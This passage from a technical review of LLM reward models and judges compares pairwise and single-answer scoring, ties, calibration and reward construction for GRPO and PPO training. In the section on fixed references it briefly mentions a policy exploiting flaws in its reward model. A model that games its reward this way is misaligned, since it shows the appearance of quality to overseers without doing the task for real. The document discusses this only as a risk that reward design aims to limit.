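The flips would still affect groups with scores on both sides of 4, which might explain the initial drop. Repeating the 50% test with the constant reward would help check this explanation, because that reward doesn't increase as a gap widens. The pairwise judge also received no reward for wider gaps, and its accuracy fell from 81.4% to 53.0% within 32 steps and stayed near chance.

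Jian and colleagues also credit the averaging of several assessments with helping PaTaRM preserve the ranking ability it had after fine-tuning. That is a reasonable explanation of the recovery, and preserving this ability is useful because bad data may do less lasting damage. But the recovery doesn't show that PaTaRM can extract preferences from very noisy labels.

Random flips are also less harmful than the errors annotators make. If annotators tend to prefer longer answers, their mistakes share that bias, and averaging more assessments won't remove it. In Song and colleagues' results, average accuracy on two benchmarks was 70.7% when pairs with only slight preferences were included and 72.9% without them. A team with graded comparisons should try dropping the slight ones before relying on the training method to handle them.

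### Scoring each criterion and breaking ties

A judge that writes a score out of 10 often gives two answers the same score. Song and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter judge tied on 8.2% of test pairs. Averaging two assessments of each answer reduced ties to 2.3%, and averaging eight reduced them to 0.47%. Average accuracy on four benchmarks rose from 77.2% with one assessment to 81.4% with eight.

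A tie counts as half correct, so resolving every tie correctly would have added at most about 3.6 points. The gain was 4.2 points, so averaging must also have corrected some pairs that the judge had put in the wrong order.

Jiang and colleagues split the scoring between two models. One generates a rubric for the prompt, and the other classifies each criterion as met or unmet by the answer. With these yes-or-no decisions, the score is the weighted share of criteria met, and ties are very common. For example, two answers that each meet four of five equally weighted criteria both score 0.8.

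To separate them, RUBRIC-ARROW uses the judge's probabilities in place of its decisions. The score for each criterion is the probability of "true" minus the probability of "false", so a confident yes is close to 1 and a hesitant one is close to 0. Suppose the two probabilities always add up to 1, and the judge's probabilities of "true" are:

| | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 | Criterion 4 | Criterion 5 | Yes-or-no score | Probability-based score |
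|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.8 | 0.52 |
| Answer B | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.8 | 0.32 |

Answer A now wins because the judge was more confident that it met the first four criteria. Using that confidence takes no extra sampling, unlike averaging eight assessments.

Confidence seems to identify the better answer more reliably on some tests than on others. Yes-or-no scoring produced ties on 140 of 488 pairs from InfoBench, a test of following detailed instructions. Using probabilities to break those ties gave the right answer in 98 cases, compared with the 70 expected by chance. On IFBench, which also tests instruction following, using probabilities resolved 68 of 115 ties correctly but also changed some decisions that had been correct. With each original tie counted as half correct, accuracy rose from 78.3% to 83.6% on InfoBench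 but only from 70.4% to 70.9% on IFBench.

Jiang and colleagues compare their scoring with random probabilities, which overturn many correct decisions. A better control would keep those decisions and break only the ties at random. On IFBench, this control would have done almost as well as their method.

### Training the rubric writer and the judge in turn

RUBRIC-ARROW alternates between training a judge and training a rubric writer. While the rubric writer is fixed, the judge receives a reward of 1 each time it scores the preferred answer above the rejected answer's average score, or the rejected answer below the preferred answer's average, and 0 otherwise. While the judge is fixed, the rubric writer produces several rubrics for a prompt and receives a reward of 1 for each rubric under which the judge scores the preferred answer higher, with a penalty for long or repetitive rubrics. Removing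 this penalty lowered average accuracy from 73.1% to 72.3%.

The judge's training also differs from IRPM's in how it groups assessments. Song and colleagues apply GRPO separately to the chosen and rejected answers, while Jiang and colleagues put all the assessments of both answers in one group. The difference matters if, for example, every assessment of the chosen answer is on the wrong side and one assessment of the rejected answer is on the right side. With separate groups, all the assessments of the chosen answer have the same reward, so they don't contribute to the GRPO update. In a shared group, their reward is below the average, so GRPO makes them less likely.

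Each method also relies on something besides which answer won.

| Method | Reward for a score on the right side | Additional supervision |
|---|---|---|
| PaTaRM | 1.2 or 1.4, depending on the margin; otherwise 0 | Scored assessments from a 72-billion-parameter model |
| IRPM | +1 if the score clears the required margin; otherwise −1 | Annotators' grades for how much better an answer is |
| RUBRIC-ARROW | 1; otherwise 0 | Existing rubrics, and criterion labels from GPT-5-mini |

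The extra supervision from GPT-5-mini's labels seems to account for most of RUBRIC-ARROW's improvement. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B averaged 57.3% accuracy across ten benchmark scores when prompted to write rubrics and judge single answers. Initial fine-tuning on GPT-5-mini's labels raised the average to 69.3%. Reinforcement learning on comparisons alone then raised it to 73.1%, adding 3.8 of the 15.8 points gained.

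The same is true when the reward model trains a policy. Jiang and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, whose average score on tests of instruction following and chat rose from 56.1 to 63.6 with the fine-tuned judge and to 65.4 with the fully trained one. A team that can afford good labels from a larger model should therefore test the fine-tuned judge by itself before building the alternating procedure.

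### Accuracy and cost against other judges

Song and colleagues provide the most useful comparison with other kinds of reward model, because they trained several on the same 21,000 pairs with the same 32-billion-parameter base model. Averaged across RM-Bench and JudgeBench, the Bradley-Terry model scored 71.6%, IRPM 77.1%, and a pairwise generative judge 77.7%. The pairwise judge beat IRPM on RM-Bench (84.3% to 79.6%) and trailed it on JudgeBench (71.1% to 74.6%), although JudgeBench is small enough that the second gap could be chance.

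The advantage over Bradley-Terry comes partly from writing a critique. Removing the critique from the 8-billion-parameter IRPM model lowered its average from 74.0% to 71.6%. The critiques also seem connected to the scores, because the scores GPT-5 inferred from the critiques alone had a correlation of 0.89 with the model's actual scores.

IRPM and PaTaRM perform about equally well. Song and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter IRPM model scored 85.7% on RewardBench and 77.9% on RM-Bench, compared with 84.3% and 78.7% for PaTaRM. Each method is slightly ahead on one benchmark and their training data differ, so these scores are no reason to prefer one reward formula over the other.

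The case for scoring answers singly is stronger on cost. Song and colleagues measured the time needed to train each reward model and then use it to train a policy:

| Reward model | Hours to train it | Hours to train the policy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 21 | 38 | 59 |
| RM-R1, a pairwise generative judge | 60 | 108 | 168 |
| IRPM | 82 | 47 | 129 |

IRPM took longer to train than the pairwise judge, but it later saved more time than the extra training took. A team that reuses IRPM for several policies would save 61 hours on each one. The Bradley-Terry model is still by far the fastest overall, so a team that only needs rankings should check whether written critiques improve them enough to justify more than twice the total time.

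### Why the scores are not absolute

Jian and colleagues describe PaTaRM as filling a need for absolute quality assessment. It can score a single answer, but its training doesn't determine what the score means.

Subtracting 2 from every score in the worked example gives the chosen answer 6, 5, 3 and 4, and the rejected answer 2, 4, 5 and 1. The averages fall to 4.5 and 3, but the margins and rewards all stay the same. Such a shift also leaves the rewards unchanged in IRPM and for the judge in RUBRIC-ARROW. All three methods, like the Bradley-Terry loss, therefore leave a prompt-level offset undetermined.

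The offset isn't entirely free in practice. Scores must stay within a fixed range, while a Bradley-Terry model can give an answer −30. The instructions also describe what each band of scores means, and the judge starts with a scale it learned earlier. But none of this stopped PaTaRM's scores from moving. Jian and colleagues tracked the average scores for the same set of RewardBench answers during training:

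| Training step | 8B, chosen | 8B, rejected | 14B, chosen | 14B, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.77 | 4.54 | 7.91 | 4.38 |
| 80 | 5.98 | 2.10 | 7.45 | 3.45 |
| 112 | 5.91 | 1.79 | 7.13 | 3.07 |
| 160 | 6.66 | 2.04 | 6.74 | 2.58 |

The PaTaRM paper uses these figures to show, correctly, that the method doesn't widen the gap by inflating its scores without limit. But the scores of both kinds of answer fell. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the midpoint between the two averages dropped from 6.2 to 4.4, even though the answers hadn't changed.

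This is harmless for GRPO and Best-of-N, which ignore any shift that is equal for all answers to a prompt, but it can cause errors when a fixed threshold is used. Suppose a team keeps only the training examples that score at least 6. The average chosen answer passes at step 0 with 7.77 but fails at step 112 with 5.91, so the team would discard many good answers just because it had changed checkpoints.

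Comparing scores across prompts is risky for the same reason, and PaTaRM also writes some of its criteria afresh for each answer, which gives its scale another way to vary. Song and colleagues say that IRPM's scores are comparable across candidate sets, which is an advantage over listwise judging. But their explanation concerns answers to a fixed prompt, so it doesn't establish that a 7 on one prompt equals a 7 on another.

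A team that needs thresholds can get most of the benefit of comparisons and add a small set of ratings at the end. After choosing the final checkpoint, it can have the same annotators rate a few hundred answers from many prompts and plot their ratings against the judge's scores for each task. If a score of 6 corresponds to a rating of 4 out of 5 for summaries but only 3 for code, the two tasks need different thresholds. If ratings at the same score still vary widely from prompt to prompt within a task, no single threshold will work well for that task, and the team would do better to filter by rank within each prompt or train on ratings directly.

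## Matching the criteria and the judging format to the task

A team can adapt a judge to a task by changing the criteria or the judging format. Jian and colleagues call PaTaRM "task-adaptive" because it changes the criteria.

### Fixed criteria for each task and new ones for each answer

PaTaRM's instructions include one or two fixed criteria for each kind of task and describe what each band of scores means.

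| Task | Fixed criteria | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | Usefulness | An accurate, well-structured answer with helpful extra detail |
| Mathematics | Correctness, logic | The right result, reached by suitable methods in a clear order |
| Code | Correctness, logic | Code that runs and gives the expected output, with a suitable algorithm |
| Safety | Safety | A polite refusal of harmful requests, and a proper answer to legitimate ones |
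| Instruction following | Coverage, constraints | An answer that does everything the prompt asks and nothing it rules out |

The judge then writes one to three criteria of its own. In one published example, the prompt asks for a very easy way to clean a showerhead. For the better answer, which suggests soaking it in a bag of vinegar, PaTaRM adds simplicity and safety precautions to the fixed criterion of usefulness. It gives the answer 9 for usefulness, 8 for simplicity, 7 for precautions and 8.3 overall. The worse answer, which suggests scrubbing with a brush, gets 6, 7 and 2 on those criteria, 4 on an added comprehensiveness criterion, and 4.8 overall.

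The judge chooses how to weigh the criteria, and not always in the same way. The worse answer's overall score of 4.8 is the plain average of its four scores (4.75), but the better answer's 8.3 is above its plain average of 8.0. The judge also scored only the worse answer on comprehensiveness. These inconsistencies don't matter when one answer is this much better, but they could decide the order of two close ones.

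Jian and colleagues tested the two kinds of criteria separately on RewardBench. Each row shows the version's peak during training.

| Criteria | Average | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed only | 80.4 | 92.5 | 64.7 | 77.0 | 87.2 |
| Generated only | 81.2 | 88.6 | 70.4 | 82.0 | 83.8 |
| Both | 81.4 | 90.8 | 67.5 | 80.3 | 87.0 |

The combination's 0.2-point lead over generated criteria is too small to mean much. In the paper's main results, the 8-billion-parameter model's average has a standard deviation of 0.31 across four random seeds, so the gap between two runs of the same method would have a standard deviation of about 0.4. The 1.0-point lead over fixed criteria is more than twice that, but comparing peak test-set scores favors the version whose scores fluctuate most. The full system averages 84.3 in the main results but only 81.4 in the ablation,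 so the ablation probably used a different setup, and its runs may have varied by a different amount.

The differences within categories are much larger. Fixed criteria did better on chat and reasoning by 3 to 4 points, and generated criteria did better on hard chat and safety by 5 to 6. The deviations across seeds for these categories are about 0.5 to 1.1. Combining the two kinds of criteria gave a score between theirs in every category. Picking the better kind for each category in hindsight would give an average of 83.0, but a team can't tell in advance which chat prompts will have answers that are hard to tell apart. If it instead used generated criteria for all chat, the average would be just over 82, about 0.6 points better than the combination.

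The fixed safety criterion did surprisingly badly, given that safety seems like the task most suited to a fixed rule. This may be because the judge had little practice at applying the criterion. Jian and colleagues sorted their main training data into mathematics, code and chat, with no separate safety category.

### Solving the problem before judging

In *RM-R1*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) vary the judge's procedure as well as its criteria by task. Their judge first classifies the prompt as chat or reasoning. For chat, which includes safety questions, it writes a weighted rubric, justifies the weights, and uses the rubric to compare the two answers. For reasoning, which includes mathematics and code, it solves the problem itself and then compares both answers with its own solution. The judging format is pairwise in both cases.

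A 32-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning alone averaged 89.5 on RewardBench. Adding rubrics raised the average to 90.1, and then adding the classification raised it to 90.8. Most of the last gain came from reasoning, where the score rose from 94.2 to 96.3, while the score on ordinary chat fell from 93.0 to 92.3. Chen and colleagues call the classification indispensable, which is too strong for a gain of 0.7 points with no estimate of the variation between runs. The gain on reasoning is more convincing, because solving the problem first should help most there.

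The reasoning and chat categories overlap. The instructions classify questions that need domain knowledge as reasoning, and factual conversation as chat, so a question about the symptoms of sickle-cell disease could go in either. RM-R1 treated it as chat, gave accuracy 40% of the weight, and marked one answer down partly for listing vision loss as a symptom. But vision problems are a known complication of the disease, and giving accuracy more weight doesn't help if the judge has its facts wrong.

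### Giving every answer the same criteria

When RM-R1 compares two chat answers, it applies one rubric to both. PaTaRM writes a new rubric for each answer when it scores them singly, but single-answer judges can also share criteria across answers. *CE-RM* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter judge that writes criteria from the prompt and applies them to every answer, one at a time, and reports that it outperforms much larger pairwise judges on common benchmarks and in Best-of-N. Some of the advantage of comparisons may therefore come from using the same criteria for both answers. If a single-answer judge performs worse than a pairwise one, a team should try shared criteria before changing the format, since writing them adds only one call per prompt.

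Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *UniCreative*, also write criteria from the prompt, but for a pairwise judge of creative writing. For example, a scary story might be judged on atmosphere and a plot twist, and a greeting card on warmth and brevity. Training on about 49,000 comparisons raised the 8-billion-parameter judge's agreement with the reference preferences on story pairs from 68.8% to 80.7%. This doesn't show how much the criteria helped, because training on the comparisons could have improved the judge without the criteria.

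Some task-specific criteria don't need a judge. When Wei and colleagues train a policy, a program deducts 5 points if a long story was written without an outline or a short poem was written with one.

### One judge, two formats

The best evidence on changing the judging format comes from PaTaRM's appendix, where the same model judges RM-Bench both pairwise and pointwise. The table gives accuracy in percent.

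| | 8B, one answer | 8B, two answers | Change | 14B, one answer | 14B, two answers | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 66.4 | 74.5 | +8.1 | 66.7 | 74.9 | +8.2 |
| Code | 70.2 | 75.7 | +5.5 | 74.1 | 76.7 | +2.6 |
| Mathematics | 90.2 | 91.9 | +1.7 | 91.1 | 91.8 | +0.7 |
| Safety | 88.1 | 85.4 | −2.7 | 89.3 | 87.7 | −1.6 |
| Average | 78.7 | 81.9 | +3.2 | 80.3 | 82.8 | +2.5 |

Comparisons did better on everything except safety, where scores dropped. Safety scores deviate by about 0.2 to 0.5 across seeds, so the drop is probably more than seed noise at both model sizes.

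This suggests scoring safety answers individually and comparing answers for the other tasks. The smaller model's average would then be (74.5 + 75.7 + 91.9 + 88.1)/4 = 82.6, up from 81.9 with comparisons throughout, and the larger model's would rise from 82.8 to 83.2. Most of the improvement over single scores therefore comes from using comparisons for every task, and adapting the format to the task adds only 0.7 and 0.4 points.

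Even those gains are probably overestimates, because the rule comes from the same results it is supposed to improve. On RewardBench, which is a fairer check, single scores for safety beat comparisons by only 0.3 points for the larger model and by 0.8 or 1.4 for the smaller one (two of the paper's tables give different single-score figures). Applying the rule there would raise the smaller model's average by at most 0.35 points and the larger model's by less than 0.1.

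The other task differences don't hold across benchmarks either. On RewardBench, comparisons helped the smaller model most on reasoning, by more than 7 points, and by only 1.9 points on ordinary chat. On RM-Bench, they helped most on chat and very little on mathematics. A team therefore can't predict the benefit of comparisons from a label like "chat" or "reasoning".

The two formats also didn't get equal training. Jian and colleagues say they trained PaTaRM only on single answers and then gave it pairwise instructions without further training, although their description of the data also mentions pairwise fine-tuning examples. A judge trained to compare answers might do better on safety as well. The gains on chat and code are more impressive because they came in the format the judge was trained on less.

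### How much of the gap comes from ties

Jian and colleagues don't say how they count ties between single scores. If they count them as errors, a tie rate of 16% on chat would be enough to explain the 8-point gap, because counting those ties as half correct would add 8 points. PaTaRM gives scores such as 8.3, so it probably ties less often than a judge that gives only whole numbers.

Ties can be very common on a short scale. *PersEvalBench* (2026) tests whether judges can tell when an answer uses information about the user appropriately. Five judges scored each answer in 403 pairs separately from 1 to 5, and also compared the two answers in each pair directly. Separate scoring put the better answer ahead in 63.0% of cases, tied in 35.9%, and put the worse answer ahead in about 1%. Direct comparison was right in 89.0% of cases. If ties count as half correct, the accuracy of separate scoring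 rises to 81.0%, and the gap shrinks from 26 points to 8.

Ties don't fully explain why comparisons beat single scores. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) tests two language-model judges against the reward an agent later collected. Comparisons were more accurate than single scores for both judges, even with ties counted as half correct. The stronger judge ranked more accurately than the weaker one but scored less accurately, because it gave so many 0s and 9s that half of the pairs compared within a training checkpoint were ties.

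Before a team switches a task from pointwise scores to pairwise comparisons, it should count how often the scores tie, because a finer scale or averaged scores may provide most of the same improvement.

### Whether an absolute standard favors single scores

Ties can't explain why PaTaRM did worse on safety when given both answers. A plausible explanation is that safety has an absolute standard. Explaining how to write a phishing email is wrong however poor the other answer is, but a detailed explanation may look more helpful next to a two-line refusal. Scoring each answer alone removes that contrast. The PaTaRM results don't test this explanation.

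Wei and colleagues argue instead for comparisons in creative writing. They say it has no definitive right answer, so a score of 8 out of 10 is ambiguous without something to compare it with. They also argue that comparisons remove variation caused by the difficulty of the prompt. But a prompt's difficulty shifts the scores of all its answers by the same amount. Like the ambiguity of an 8, this matters mainly for setting cut-offs and comparing scores across prompts. They didn't test their judge on single answers, so their results don't show that comparisons work better for creative writing.

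For mathematics, *RealMath-Eval* (2026) makes a case for single scores. A judge marking a student's solution against a rubric and a reference answer has to decide how much partial credit to give when a step is missing, and knowing that one solution is better than another doesn't determine the amount. This is a good reason to ask the judge for a score, but not necessarily a reason to show it only one answer.

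*MENLO* (2025) uses judges to grade how natural answers sound to native speakers of 47 languages. The judges did better when they saw two answers together, even though the detailed rubrics should make it possible to grade each answer alone. Seeing two answers raised accuracy at picking the preferred answer by up to 18.0 points, and macro-F1, which measures how well the grades match the reference grades, by up to 12.4. Even with worked examples added to the single-answer instructions, preference accuracy was 15.1 points lower on average than with two answers. A second answer seems to provide a reference point even when the team wants an absolute grade.

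Tasks with the same name can also be judged by different standards. In coding, a program can test whether a function returns the right number, but people choosing between two working web pages may also care about layout. *CriterAlign* (2026) predicts people's preferences between answers to coding prompts. The versions that score each answer separately on generated criteria reached 47.5–50.3% accuracy, and the best version of another single-answer rubric method reached 55.0%. The full system, which compares the answers on each criterion, reached 66.3%. It also discards criteria whose verdicts change when the answer order is reversed and uses guidance based on human preferences, so the change of format accounts for only part of the gain.

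One task can contain both kinds of standard. In *The Human Creativity Benchmark* (2026), creative professionals compare outputs without a rubric and then rate them on separate scales, some for qualities a model should reliably get right and others for matters of taste. A team could divide a judge's work in the same way. For an advertising task, the judge could score each slogan on whether it names the product and keeps to the word limit, then compare the passing slogans to decide which is wittier. This would match the format to each criterion rather than to the task as a whole, but it needs testing.

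### Agreement and calibration in video

*WorldReasonBench* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) compared pairwise and pointwise judging on about 6,000 pairs of generated videos. Fifteen annotators rated each video from 1 to 5 for reasoning, consistency over time and appearance, and the researchers turned the weighted ratings into pairs. Language-model judges that can process video then either compared two videos or scored one at a time on the same three qualities.

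With reasoning on, Qwen3.5-27B agreed with people on 67.7% of pairs when it compared two videos and 57.9% when it scored each video separately. Excluding ties narrowed the gap from 9.9 points to 5.4, with agreement at 73.1% and 67.6%. Comparisons did better even though the human labels were derived from ratings of individual videos, which, if anything, should have favored separate scoring.

Wu and colleagues conclude that comparisons are better for agreement and single scores for calibration, but their evidence for calibration is weaker. The judges' scores had a rank correlation of up to 0.655 with people's, but rank correlation measures only whether the scores are in the right order, not whether a 4 from the judge means the same as a 4 from an annotator. Pairwise verdicts also don't give each video a score, so the two formats couldn't be compared on calibration. A team that needs a score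 for each video can use single scores, but would still have to calibrate them.

The results also show whether the best format depends on the type of task. The table gives the accuracy of comparisons minus that of single scores, in percentage points, with ties included.

| Judge | World knowledge | Human-centered | Logic | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | +6.2 | +9.2 | +14.0 | +8.8 |
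| Gemini 3.1 Flash | −8.4 | −1.8 | +0.6 | +2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning | +10.1 | +12.2 | +11.8 | −1.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, reasoning | +9.4 | +9.8 | +10.0 | +10.1 |

No category favors single scores for every judge, and the largest Qwen model gains about 10 points from comparisons in all four categories. On world knowledge, comparisons help three of the judges and hurt Gemini. A rule such as "score safety answers singly" may therefore work for one team's judge but not for another's.

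Better criteria may matter more than the choice between pairwise and pointwise judging. Wu and colleagues wrote five to seven questions with known answers for each test case, such as whether events happen in the right order. A judge answered them for one video at a time. Ranking 11 entries from video generators by their share of correct answers produced a correlation of 0.927 with people's ranking, compared with 0.804 for a ranking based on pairwise verdicts. The questions had the advantage of known answers, and 11 is a small number of entries to rank, but the result shows that pointwise judging can work well when the criteria are specific enough to check.

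### Choosing the format automatically

No published method seems to learn which judging format to use for each task. The judge from Yang and colleagues can rate responses or compare them, but a label determines which it does. RM-R1 chooses its own judging procedure but always compares responses.

The nearest method is in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025), which sends a pair of answers to a stronger judge when the reward model is uncertain about them. It chooses a judge for each pair rather than a format for each task. A similar method could adapt the format by scoring each answer separately and comparing only those with close scores. With eight answers, scoring them all and then comparing the top three in both orders takes 8 + 6 = 14 calls, compared with 28 for comparing every pair once. Tasks with more ties would get more comparisons without anyone having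 to classify the prompt.

### Default formats

Liu and colleagues recommend scoring answers individually when each one needs its own score, and comparing them when only relative quality matters. The table adds the task properties discussed above. Where an entry is marked "hypothesis", no experiment has isolated the effect of the judging format for that kind of task.

| Property of the task | Default | Support |
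|---|---|---|
| Answers must pass a fixed cut-off, or each prompt has only one answer | Score singly and calibrate against human ratings | Follows from the use, since a comparison gives no absolute score |
| The judge ranks answers to one prompt, and quality has several aspects | Compare | Tested on chat and code with PaTaRM, and on video with several judges, though not all of them benefited |
| Single scores often tie | Score singly, then compare close answers | Hypothesis, although the tie rates in *PersEvalBench* suggest it would help |
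| A detailed rubric sets an absolute standard | Show two answers and ask for a grade for each | Tested for language quality in *MENLO*; hypothesis elsewhere |
| The problem has one right answer that the judge can work out | Solve it first, then use either format | Solving first has some support for comparisons in RM-R1; the choice of format is a hypothesis |
| Some requests are harmful | Score singly | Hypothesis, from a small effect in one family of judges that shrank on a second benchmark |
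| Quality is a matter of taste, as in creative writing | Compare, with criteria written from the prompt | Hypothesis, argued by Wei and colleagues |
| Firm requirements and taste both matter | Score the requirements singly and compare for taste | Hypothesis |

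## Turning judgments into rewards for policy training

A team with a pairwise judge has to convert its verdicts into one number per answer before training the policy on them. The conversion rule affects how many judge calls each prompt needs and what the policy learns.

### Win rates and cycles

The most direct rule is to compare every pair of answers in a group and reward each answer with its win rate, the share of its opponents that it beat. Suppose the policy samples four answers, and the judge prefers A to the other three, B to C and D, and C to D. The win rates are 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.37. GRPO subtracts the mean from each win rate and divides by the standard deviation to get the answer's advantage, which sets how strongly training pushes the policy towards or away from that answer.

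Now suppose the judge's verdicts form a cycle: A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. D still loses to all three.

| Answer | Wins, consistent verdicts | Advantage | Wins, with the cycle | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | +1.34 | 2 | +0.58 |
| B | 2 | +0.45 | 2 | +0.58 |
| C | 1 | −0.45 | 2 | +0.58 |
| D | 0 | −1.34 | 0 | −1.73 |

The policy no longer learns any difference between A, B and C, and it moves away from D more strongly even though D's own results haven't changed. If the group contained only A, B and C, every win rate would be 0.5 and the policy would learn nothing from the prompt under GRPO.

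In RRC (ranking-based reward construction), Wang and colleagues repair cycles by asking the judge about each pair several times, then looking for the ranking that contradicts the fewest votes (the Kemeny rule). Suppose the judge votes eight times on each pair and prefers A to B by 8–0, B to C by 6–2, and C to A by 5–3. Their program accepts the clearest result first, so it places A above B and then B above C. Those two results imply that A is above C, so the program overrules the 5–3 vote, and the rewards return to 3, 2, 1 and 0.

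Leaving out this repair lowered the trained policy's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 0.6 points with a 3-billion-parameter judge and 1.9 points with an 8-billion-parameter one. The benchmark has 805 prompts, which gives each win rate a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the benefit is uncertain. Repair can also create a difference where none exists. If A, B and C are equally good, a 5–3 vote is probably due to chance, and equal rewards would reflect their quality better than rewards of 3, 2 and 1.

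When the judge is consistent, four answers always get 3, 2, 1 and 0 wins, whether A is far better than B or barely better. Win counts then don't reflect the size of the gap between answers, though Wang and colleagues argue that they do. A team could keep some of this information by counting a 5–3 vote as five-eighths of a win. *Think-RM* (2025) keeps it by building advantages from graded preference strengths. When the judge gives only a plain verdict, the method divides the verdict by the length of the judge's reasoning, on the assumption that longer reasoning means a closer call.

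### Counting the calls

Comparing all pairs takes many more judge calls as groups grow. The table shows the number of calls for 16 answers to one prompt. Judges often favor whichever answer comes first (or second), so many teams run each comparison in both orders, which doubles the number of calls.

| Method | Calls, one order | Calls, both orders |
|---|---|---|
| Score each answer singly | 16 | Not needed |
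| Compare all pairs | 120 | 240 |
| Compare with one answer from the group | 15 | 30 |
| Compare with one outside reference | 16 | 32 |
| Compare with eight outside references | 128 | 256 |
| Single-elimination bracket | 15 | 30 |
| Seeded single-elimination bracket | 30 | 60 |

Picking the order of each pair at random, as Wang and colleagues do, also reduces order bias and takes less compute. It adds noise to individual verdicts but doesn't consistently favor any answer.

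*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) describes the version that uses one answer from the group as the pivot. This method picks the pivot at random from the sampled answers, compares every other answer with it in both orders, and gives the pivot its average score over all the comparisons. Two answers that both beat the pivot are never compared with each other, so they get the same reward if the judge returns only verdicts, without scores.

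In practice, developers have used methods that need many comparisons and methods that need fewer. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), from NVIDIA, compares all pairs of answers. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that NVIDIA replaced cyclical comparisons among the policy's own answers with comparisons to one fixed answer from another model, Gemma 4 31B-it. NVIDIA's judge in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) scores each of two answers from 1 to 5 and also ranks the pair on a six-point scale.

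### Keeping a fixed reference throughout training

Xu, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF*, use comparisons both to train the judge and to reward the policy. The judge reads the policy's answer *y* and a fixed reference answer *y\** to the same prompt, and the reward is the estimated probability that *y* is better, averaged over both orders:

reward = ½ × [P(*y* better, with *y* first) + P(*y* better, with *y\** first)]

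If the judge gives an answer 0.8 in one order and 0.6 in the other, the reward is the average, 0.7. An answer identical to the reference gets exactly 0.5, because averaging cancels any preference for the first position.

The reward can't exceed 1, so improving an answer that already clearly beats the reference raises the reward very little. Xu and colleagues argue that this discourages the policy from exploiting flaws in the reward model. They trained with PPO. GRPO would weaken the protection because it magnifies small differences in reward.

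PPO's critic has to predict a reward that depends on a reference the policy isn't given. Xu and colleagues tried critics with and without access to the reference. Giving the critic access improved the trained policy by 2 to 3 points on five of six kinds of task and made little difference on the sixth, instruction following. GRPO has no critic, so teams using it don't have to make this choice.

On a 70-billion-parameter model, the pairwise system averaged 52.3 on an internal test set, compared with 50.9 for ordinary PPO with a scalar reward model. On public benchmarks, it gained 4.0 points on KOR-Bench, a reasoning test, 3.0 on the science test GPQA, and 2.4 on IFEval, which tests instruction following. It lost 1.5 points on LiveCodeBench and 0.5 on BBH. The experiment changed both the judge and the reward rule, so it's unclear which one helped. A useful control would have subtracted the scalar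 model's score for the reference from its score for the answer and passed the difference through a sigmoid.

The choice of reference also matters. Xu and colleagues sampled several answers from the starting model and kept the one that a pointwise reward model scored highest. With a smaller policy, the final average was 39.2 when the reference was a single random sample, 41.7 when it was the best of 30, and 41.2 when it was the best of 50. They suggest that picking from more than 30 samples favors answers the scorer overrates. The worst of five gave 40.1, which was still better than a random sample. They attribute this to random references varying in quality from prompt to prompt, so that a reward of 0.7 means something different each time. These differences are small and reported without error estimates.

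### Brackets and seeding

In a single-elimination bracket, a judge compares answers in pairs and only the winners continue. Sixteen answers need 15 comparisons, but eight answers lose in the first round, and the bracket doesn't rank those eight against each other. Even with a perfect judge, the second-best answer reaches the final of a random bracket only 8 times in 15, because otherwise it loses to the best answer in an earlier round.

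Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ArenaRL*, reduce this problem by seeding the bracket:

1. The policy writes one answer by always taking its most likely next token. The judge compares every other answer with this one and scores both.
2. A program sorts the answers by score and pairs the highest with the lowest, the second highest with the second lowest, and so on.
3. Winners advance until one is left. Answers that go out in the same round are ordered by their average score so far.
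4. The reward is 1 − rank/(N − 1), where the winner's rank is 0 and the last answer's is N − 1.

One study used groups of eight to train an 8-billion-parameter model to plan trips with search and navigation tools, then measured how often the model's plans beat those of a stronger model.

| Ranking method | Comparisons for 8 answers | Win rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| One reference answer | 7 | 27.8% |
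| Swiss system (answers with equal records meet) | 12 | 28.3% |
| Double elimination, random start | 14 | 30.2% |
| Seeded bracket | 14 | 32.5% |
| All pairs | 28 | 32.9% |

The model's win rate started at 16.4%, so every method helped. The seeded bracket used half as many comparisons as all pairs and did about as well. With 250 test prompts, each win rate has a standard error of roughly 3 points, so the order of the five methods is less certain than it appears in the table.

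Group size made a bigger difference. With the seeded bracket, the win rate rose from 20.8% for groups of 2 to 32.5% for groups of 8 and 41.8% for groups of 16.

Policies trained on single scores reached only 16.4% and 17.2%. But the single-score judge read just the final answer, while the pairwise judge also read the policy's reasoning and tool calls. That extra information could explain some of the gap.

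### When single scores bunch together

Zhang and colleagues attribute the weak results from single scores to score compression. As a policy improves, its answers become more alike, and a judge might score them all between 0.8 and 0.9. The random variation in the judge's scores can then be as large as the real differences between answers, and GRPO magnifies both when it divides by the standard deviation.

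Rankings have a similar problem, because the top-ranked answer in a group of four gets +1.34 even if it ranked first by chance. Comparisons help with answers of similar quality only if the judge is more accurate when it is given both at once.

Wang and colleagues checked for score compression in a pointwise generative model that writes a critique and then a quality label. The score, which was the probability of the positive label, was below 0.1 for 42.3% of answers, above 0.9 for 46.0%, and in between for 11.7%. The critique usually determines the label before the model writes it, so two good answers of different quality can both score close to 1.

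This result tests one way of extracting a score. It pools all the answers, so it doesn't measure how often two answers of similar quality get the same score. Averaging several sampled scores, as Song and colleagues did with IRPM, might give different scores to answers that these probabilities don't separate. Wang and colleagues didn't train a policy with the pointwise generative model, so their policy results don't compare RRC with that kind of judge.

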